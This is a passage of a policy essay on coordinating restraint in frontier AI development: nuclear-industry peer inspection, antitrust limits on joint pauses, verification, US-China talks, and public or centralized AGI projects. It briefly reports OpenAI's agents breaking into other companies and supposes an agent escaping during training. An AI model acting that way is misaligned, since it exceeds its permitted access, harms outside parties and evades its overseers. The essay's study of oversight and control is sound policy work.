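The Trump administration's main objection is that American rules don't bind China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. This is a strong objection to a long national halt if one believes, as Bessent does, that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. It is much weaker against audits or a 60-day test, which would use up only part of an American lead. An accident at an American company would also hurt Americans whatever Chinese developers were doing.

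Much of the pressure that American developers describe comes from one another. A rule that covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would remove part of it even if no foreign company obeyed. Governments can also apply their rules to foreign companies that want to sell to their customers, as the FAA and the EU do. This works for products sold openly, but governments can't use it to control how a company trains a model in its own country, and it works badly for models that anyone can download and run. To reach the developers of those models, and companies training abroad, governments would need an international agreement.

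## Can developers and governments agree to restrain one another?

Companies can sometimes set a common standard before any law or treaty requires one. American nuclear utilities did so in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is probably the best precedent for what AI developers now say they want, because it got companies to inspect one another's plants and act on the results.

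### Utilities that inspect one another

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each nuclear plant. Many of them work at other companies' plants, so they know the equipment and where people are likely to cut corners. They watch the work for about two weeks, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO shows these ratings to the chief executives of all the nuclear companies at a private meeting. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Chief executives, who control the budgets, therefore hear warnings that might have stopped at a plant manager, and they hear them in front of peers whose respect they want.

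A bad rating can also cost money. The utilities own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, according to Jack Devanney, a commentator who considers INPO far more effective than the NRC.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't shut down a reactor, and it has depended on a regulator that can, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's top management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other*, his history of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees also concluded that its influence rested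 partly on the industry's fear of the NRC.

INPO keeps its ratings private, which encourages plant staff to be frank but leaves the public unable to judge whether utilities grade one another gently. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that INPO's board consists of senior executives of the companies it inspects. Fear of another accident probably kept them strict. After Three Mile Island, a meltdown anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country, and the Price-Anderson Act made all the owners share the cost of a large accident.

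It also helped that most of the utilities had captive customers. An engineer in Georgia could explain to one in Ohio how to prevent a pump failure, and neither company would lose a sale.

### INPO after deregulation

INPO has outlasted the period when most of its members had captive customers. It helped the NRC write *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which covers nuclear safety, and a company developing a new type of reactor has joined it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Everyday safety didn't clearly get worse at the reactors that utilities sold, which is what one would expect if peer inspection still worked. This is fairly weak evidence that it did, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants, and owners could have become less frank with each other without visibly affecting the accident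 record.

Peer inspection can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Inspectors from INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years. Competition is at most a small part of the explanation, because the corrosion began in the 1990s and Ohio didn't open its electricity market until 2001.

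Reactors that sell into a competitive market barely compete with one another. They are cheap to run, so each normally sells all the power it can make, at a price that a gas-fired plant often sets. An owner therefore loses almost nothing by helping another avoid a breakdown. An AI developer that tells a rival how to make its agents more reliable may lose customers to that rival within weeks. INPO shows that competitors can cooperate when they have little business to take from each other, which is a much easier case than the AI industry.

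### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The AI industry's closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that four companies founded in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include SpaceX or any Chinese developer.

The Forum funds independent safety research, and its members have a voluntary agreement to share information, though few details of how this works are public. Felstead thinks the Forum is useful for agreeing on general principles and sharing some information, but that developers can more easily arrange deeper cooperation and binding commitments directly with each other. The Forum doesn't inspect its members' offices or rank them in front of their chief executives, and no insurer raises premiums on its advice.

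OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to INPO's method in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Rivals make good inspectors because they know what tends to go wrong. But the models they tested were already on sale, and unlike an INPO team, they didn't watch how people inside the company make decisions.

Sharing reports of near misses seems more achievable than mutual inspection. A report on an agent that escaped during training might reveal how its developer trained it, so companies would want an intermediary to remove those details, much as NASA protects pilots who report their mistakes. It would also help if developers believed that an accident at one company could hurt them all. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, its rivals kept their customers and their permission to operate. They therefore had much less reason to demand changes at OpenAI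 than utilities had after Three Mile Island.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

Even developers that trusted each other might be breaking the law if they agreed to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, because such agreements often raise prices. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop and release products. INPO's members avoided this problem because they agreed on how well to run their reactors, not on how much electricity to sell.

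The best-developed plan for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023). It works as follows:

1. Someone tests each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers learn of the result.
3. They pause work on similar models while researchers investigate the danger and reduce it.
4. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

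The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but nothing stops a company from continuing. A formal contract would be more reliable but much riskier legally. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders any pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause work, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

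Companies can't count on safety as a defense in an antitrust case. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

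The suspicion behind antitrust law is reasonable, because competitors can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than emissions law required, though all three had the technology to do so. AI developers that met privately to decide how much testing is enough could easily choose the least that suited them all.

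The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could make honest cooperation legally safer by publishing guidance on when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits instead of condemning it automatically. They have opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and some respondents have asked them to protect safety work. But guidance wouldn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Congress could offer more protection, as it did in 1984, when it limited the damages that joint research ventures could owe if they registered with the government.

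Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. He doesn't expect one soon. Meanwhile, public officials are asking companies to cooperate in ways that might get them sued. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the developers to work together on pacing frontier development, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), but such a letter gives a company no legal protection.

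### What people at the AI companies asked for

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, called on every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. In 2026 people inside the companies made similar calls.

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, and warns that people might lose control of AI systems if those systems began designing their own successors. The employees' petition about competitive pressure, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in late July, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman told reporters that week that he had discussed the "need to pace" development with White House officials. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief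 scientist, later set out his own view in an essay, *An Alien Mind*.

| Who | What they want | Who would have to act | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The option to slow or pause frontier development | Leading developers in several countries | Verification systems that don't exist yet, which Anthropic plans to help build |
| Petition signers | Tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development | The US government, through an international effort | Not specified |
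| Altman | Slower development, possibly, as models become more capable | Developers and the US government | Not specified |
| Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns, then mandatory safety requirements | Developers first, then governments | Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies |

Pachocki's proposals come closest to a uniform binding rule. In the meantime, he wrote, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he said broader interventions were required. According to AInauten's summary, *An Alien Mind*, he expects developers to slow down voluntarily and routinely until they agree on common safety standards. The phrase "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when its own model is too dangerous, so competitors have no obvious reason to rely on this promise.

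Years ago, OpenAI made a bolder promise in its charter. If a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become much more capable and are still competing. A company can easily avoid keeping such a promise, because it also judges whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough.

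Anthropic's conditions are more explicit. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. An agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The company says one lab could pause immediately, but this would achieve much less and would mainly change which lab was in front. Anthropic therefore asks a lot of others before it has to do anything itself, though one would expect the same of a company that sincerely believed it was in a stag hunt.

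The petition's signers ask for even less. They want the ability to slow down but don't say anyone should use it now, which helps explain how people with very different views could sign. One OpenAI researcher wrote that the world might soon need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signer opposed stopping at all. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises this wording for attracting senior support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for years, complained that the petition understates the danger.

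Mowshowitz reproduces a count in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed soon after the launch, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory. These shares are small, though many of the signers were unusually senior. In a July 28 copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of the first 1,134 signers chose to be anonymous. Some probably valued their privacy, but others may have worried about their jobs even with their employer's endorsement.

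### How would anybody know?

Without a way to check compliance, each developer has to trust rivals that would gain a great deal by cheating. Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify a difficult agreement. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and watched crews destroy the missiles.

An AI training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo because it uses the same kinds of chips as ordinary computing. An inspector may be able to find a data center from its buildings and power lines without knowing what the computers inside are doing. A developer could claim to be answering customers' questions while training a new model. Inspectors would probably need records from inside the data centers, and some way to read them without learning each company's secrets.

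Arms-control inspectors had decades to develop their methods, and Anthropic doubts that AI developers have that long. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year. That would give inspectors time to improve their methods, but the agreement would have to begin with the crude ones available now. A rough check might be enough at first if it could reliably find the largest training runs, since a company that had to split its work into small pieces to hide it would lose much of the advantage of cheating.

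### Would China pause?

Bessent's claim that America can't pause combines a prediction about China with a judgment about which risk matters most. In June 2026 he called a Chinese lead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He might therefore reject a pause even if China seemed fairly likely to keep its word.

There is little evidence about whether China would accept an agreement on restraint. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he said that AI should stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). On that occasion, at least, Trump opposed new limits more openly than Xi did. The two governments did agree to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (CBS News,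 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

By November, Bessent was preparing for a dialogue with China on superintelligence. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", though the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just beforehand (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

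None of this limits how fast anybody develops AI, and Xi gave up nothing by saying what he did. China's best models are some months behind America's, so China would gain if only America slowed down. Because it is behind, China might refuse a deal that stopped everyone where they were, especially while America was restricting China's supply of chips. These talks do make it harder to claim that China won't discuss the subject. The only way to find out whether China would pause is to offer an agreement it could accept and inspectors could check, and neither government seems to have done so.

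Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China, since other countries would probably follow. The nuclear industry has a modest precedent for cooperation between hostile powers. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow in 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to share lessons and review one another's plants. But they had just seen fallout cross borders, and they weren't competing to sell electricity to the same customers. The association also didn't prevent the accident at Fukushima, although the plant's owner was a member.

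### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring more countries into an agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI, announced in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It has four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
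- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks and incident reports are also the basis of INPO's work. But the announcement doesn't describe a limit on the speed of development, a penalty for breaking the rules or a body that would carry out the checks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards will show whether the compact is meant to contain duties an inspector can check.

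Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That makes sense if a national law would only send development elsewhere, but it leaves British developers with no new duties while negotiations continue. Politico expects trouble from American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its declarations, so the United States or China could block a strong text or sign a weak one and ignore it.

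### Who gains from a freeze?

Many people suspect that leading developers want a pause to keep their lead. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic made its proposal while it was preparing to sell shares and was worth almost $1 trillion. Live in the Future, a critical website, argued that a pause would freeze the market while Anthropic was ahead, with revenue running at $47 billion a year. It also estimated that six months without progress would cost the leading labs over $60 billion in revenue. That figure seems too high, because the labs could keep selling their existing models. They would also save the cost of training new ones, so a pause could temporarily raise their profits, the kind of result competition law is meant to prevent.

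The suspicion doesn't explain everything. OpenAI endorsed the petition even though, according to the same website, it had lower revenue than Anthropic. Employees of Google and Meta signed it too. Anthropic's investors were also paying for years of rapid growth, which a long pause would threaten. But the petition doesn't commit anyone to stop, so supporting it is a fairly weak test of whether a company would accept a loss.

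Whether a pause protects the leaders depends heavily on its design. If everyone had to stop where they were, the leaders would stay ahead. If the agreement instead capped capability, smaller developers could catch up to the cap, and the leaders would lose most of their advantage. Anthropic worries that the companies that catch up may be the least careful. A fair agreement would let newcomers reach the cap but require them to meet the same safety standards as the leaders on the way.

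Felstead supports a narrow legal exemption for safety agreements, with conditions to prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. An independent body could decide when a pause begins and ends, publish its reasons, and let the exemption expire unless the body renewed it. The companies would still have to compete on price. The body could also require them to use the computing power freed by a pause for safety research, so they would have much less to gain from pausing for the wrong reasons.

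## Could a public or protected AI developer supply the missing conditions?

A pause agreement would leave private companies in charge of frontier AI. Some people want to go further and take some or all of its development out of the market. A government could run its own developer alongside the private ones, replace them with a single project, or license a few companies and regulate them like electric utilities. A public developer would have no shareholders, a single project would have no domestic rivals, and a licensed company could recover the cost of its precautions from customers.

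### A public developer beside the private ones

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argue that the US government should own data centers, train its own models and hire the people to do it, while private companies continue their work. They also argue that companies spend too little on safety research, and that the government can't do this research well without its own frontier models. If a superintelligent system ever appears, they would prefer that public employees in a closed, classified facility handle it first, because companies have incentives to release models too soon.

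Shielding a public developer from market competition would not stop private companies from racing one another. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public developer can improve matters "in some environments". According to UChicago News, a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful too.

The two-firm race described earlier, with its prize of 100, helps show when this might work. Suppose a disaster would do 300 of harm to each firm, and the two firms trust each other enough to be careful. A careful public developer then joins as a third competitor. If a hasty firm is still four times as likely to win as a careful one, a private firm facing two careful competitors can expect 21.7 from rushing but only 16.7 from being careful. Both private firms rush, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 percent to nearly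 14. The public developer increases the risk, even though it is careful itself, because it adds a competitor to the race.

If the government instead takes over one of the two firms, the other firm's only rival is bound to be careful. The private firm then does best to be careful too, and the chance of disaster stays at 5 percent. But with a harm of 100, the private firm would still rush unless it received a share of the public developer's success, worth about 44 whenever that developer won safely. A government could offer this more easily than a company could, by licensing its discoveries cheaply to everyone, including the firm it beat.

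A public developer is therefore most likely to slow its rivals if it replaces a competitor, shares what it wins, and can't suddenly switch to racing. It also has to be capable enough that its rivals think it might win. Even then, the effect may be modest. In Gan's model of three labs, if one cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement from binding all three labs to the same slow pace.

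### How far public efforts are from the frontier

UChicago News adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model. The best-known Swiss effort is Apertus, a language model that two public universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025. They also published its training data and methods. The model handles more than 1,000 languages.

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total. California's rules for frontier models apply above 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as much. Apertus performed roughly as well as open models from 2024. That is an achievement for a small country, but a company racing to build AGI can ignore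 it. Its developers also cared more about openness and languages than about slowing other developers down.

American efforts were also small when Sitaraman and Pascal reviewed them in 2024. A national program to give researchers computing power relied on contributions from the dominant AI companies. The Energy Department's AI initiative had a budget request of $455 million, about what Anthropic spent every three days in the third quarter of 2026.

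Governments also use the phrase "public AI" for very different things. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) studied nine countries in *The Global Rise of Public AI* and found four common approaches, which they call outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. The government provides and runs the system itself only in a public option, as Sitaraman uses the term. Three writers at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, propose fellowships, shared voice data and tools for startups, according to the Economic Security Project. These proposals may be worthwhile, but they would hardly affect a race between frontier developers.

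### One project for everybody

A single project would have no domestic rival, so it could slow down without losing ground to one. The most detailed plan for such a project is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He calls the plan tentative and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He models the project on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s.

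The founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

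MacAskill thinks the project would benefit greatly from being able to pause occasionally, even for only a few months. To get far enough ahead to pause, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

One weakness is that the member countries would buy shares in the project and receive returns on them, so the governments with access to the kill switches would lose money by using them. MacAskill's examples of major decisions also don't include pausing a training run, so the United States might be able to keep one going over everyone else's objections.

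Other supporters of government control have different reasons. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project might grow into a world government, so a coalition of democracies should run the project under temporary rules. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it in the hands of oligarchs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted speed, and in 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

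### Licensed like electric companies

The third design would keep private companies but limit their number. A regulator might license three developers, keep others out of frontier work, and set prices that covered approved costs, including outside tests and spare staff. Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues offer some support for this. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda, one of those colleagues, suggests limiting the number of firms and then helping those that remain, so that they can afford to work on safety as well as on better models. The limit would have to come first, because in their model extra money makes a crowded race more dangerous.

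People who want to regulate AI like a utility usually aren't trying to shield developers from competition. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) compares AI models to electric infrastructure and points to their growing ability to help novices create biological threats. Sitaraman and Pascal want chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to be separate companies that each serve all customers on equal terms. Their precedent is the old ban on railroads owning the companies whose coal they carried. These rules are meant to increase competition among AI companies, so they would do little to protect a cautious developer and might give it more rivals.

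Such protection would also be hard to maintain. An electric company is fairly easy to protect because a second grid in the same town would be wasteful. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* points out that AI companies can match today's best model about six months later for far less money, and that some give their models away. A licensed developer that paused for a year could therefore lose its customers to a free model, possibly a foreign one, unless the law kept such models out.

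According to the essay, utility-style control of prices and quality is especially harmful because the hope of temporary market power encourages companies to innovate. This is a good argument if faster progress is the goal. Someone who thinks the race is too fast could count slower innovation as a benefit, although customers would still face higher prices or worse products.

A license might instead require each company to publish its capability research immediately. In Gan's model, if every lab did this, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that was best for the group. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some of their work secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published.

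### Would governments race instead?

Merging American developers would not remove their Chinese competitors. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), expect that China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal American models. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause later. Regulation could reduce racing among several companies without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

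MacAskill replies that a coalition could pool its resources and build a bigger lead, which would give it time to slow down at dangerous moments. Countries that agreed to stop their own frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a share of its equity. This is a better offer than telling China to accept second place. But the bigger lead would help only if the project's leaders used it to be cautious, and officials at NASA and the nuclear weapons laboratories set hard deadlines even without commercial rivals.

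### Secrecy and power

Sitaraman and Pascal consider a classified facility safer, but it would also be harder for outsiders to examine. They answer that Congress, the courts and the press can hold public employees to account, and they also want independent oversight. They add that the government is generally good at keeping dangerous materials secure. The same government mailed live anthrax to its own unprepared laboratories, which casts some doubt on that claim, although preventing theft takes different skills from preventing accidents.

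If there were only one AI project, people outside it might not know enough to spot a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 because both had the necessary experts. Hadshar and Davidson add that competitors have a reason to expose one another's malpractice, and that a small group could more easily use a single project to seize power than one of several.

They suggest remedies such as publishing the project's risk analyses, letting many companies sell access to its models, and barring it from political lobbying. But they doubt that these would be strong enough, because a very powerful project could ignore them. MacAskill's plan goes further by encrypting each model and dividing it among the founders, so that no country could take it for itself. This is a good defense against theft or a coup by one member, but it would do much less to prevent an accident that no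 member foresaw.

### Would anyone still improve it?

A protected developer might also become lazy. Adam Thierer argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs, and that the United States should reject them this time.

Sitaraman and Pascal reply by pointing to Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, where scientists invented the transistor. AT&T ran most of the country's telephones as a regulated monopoly, and the profits paid for the research. So protection from competition doesn't have to end invention. But AT&T also stopped customers from attaching other companies' devices to its network until federal regulators overruled it in 1968. A protected AI developer might likewise do excellent research while ignoring a better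 safety method that somebody else invented.

Finding people and computers may be a bigger problem. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complains that most position papers on public AI take the government's point of view and describe the industry as it used to be. Lockwood works on the computing systems behind AI, so he is partly defending his own field, but that field can change a lot in six months. Harvard's Ash Center recommends recruiting technical experts into government and training those already there. Sitaraman and Pascal think a sense of mission would attract people at lower salaries. It would surely attract some, but probably too few to catch up with companies that can offer them very valuable shares.

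*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to take control of private development. That could give the government the computers, but it can't force reluctant researchers to do good research. MacAskill would hire the existing companies instead. This would solve the staffing problem with the arrangement used at Los Alamos, where the government owns the laboratory and a contractor runs it for a fee.

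### Someone who can say stop

Any of these designs would need an overseer that can halt the work and doesn't answer to the people in charge of it. In nuclear power, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors, so in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The latest American agreement on AI provides no such overseer. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Even if the auditor finds a serious problem, the accord gives no outsider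 the power to make the company stop.

Legal power alone wouldn't be enough, because a government in a hurry can leave the overseer's seats empty, as administrations of both parties did with the safety board for the nuclear weapons sites. Congress could discourage this by making permission to train new models expire unless the overseer renewed it. An empty board would then stop the training, so officials who wanted results would have a strong reason to fill the seats.

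The developer's income also shouldn't depend on its output. Suppose a government covers a contractor's costs and adds a $200 million fee if the next model is ready by December. If the contractor pauses for three months to work on safety and misses the deadline, it loses the whole fee. If the government instead pays $50 million every quarter regardless of progress, the contractor loses no money by pausing. But it could also do poor work and still be paid. Tying the fee to safety scores would tempt managers to hide problems from inspectors, so the government would need some other way to punish neglect, such as replacing the contractor.

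A public laboratory with no contractor would still have to defend its budget. Congress decides most agencies' funding every year, and a laboratory that has been idle for months is easy to cut. Lawmakers could fund it for several years at once, as they do for warships, with money that the Navy has five years to use.
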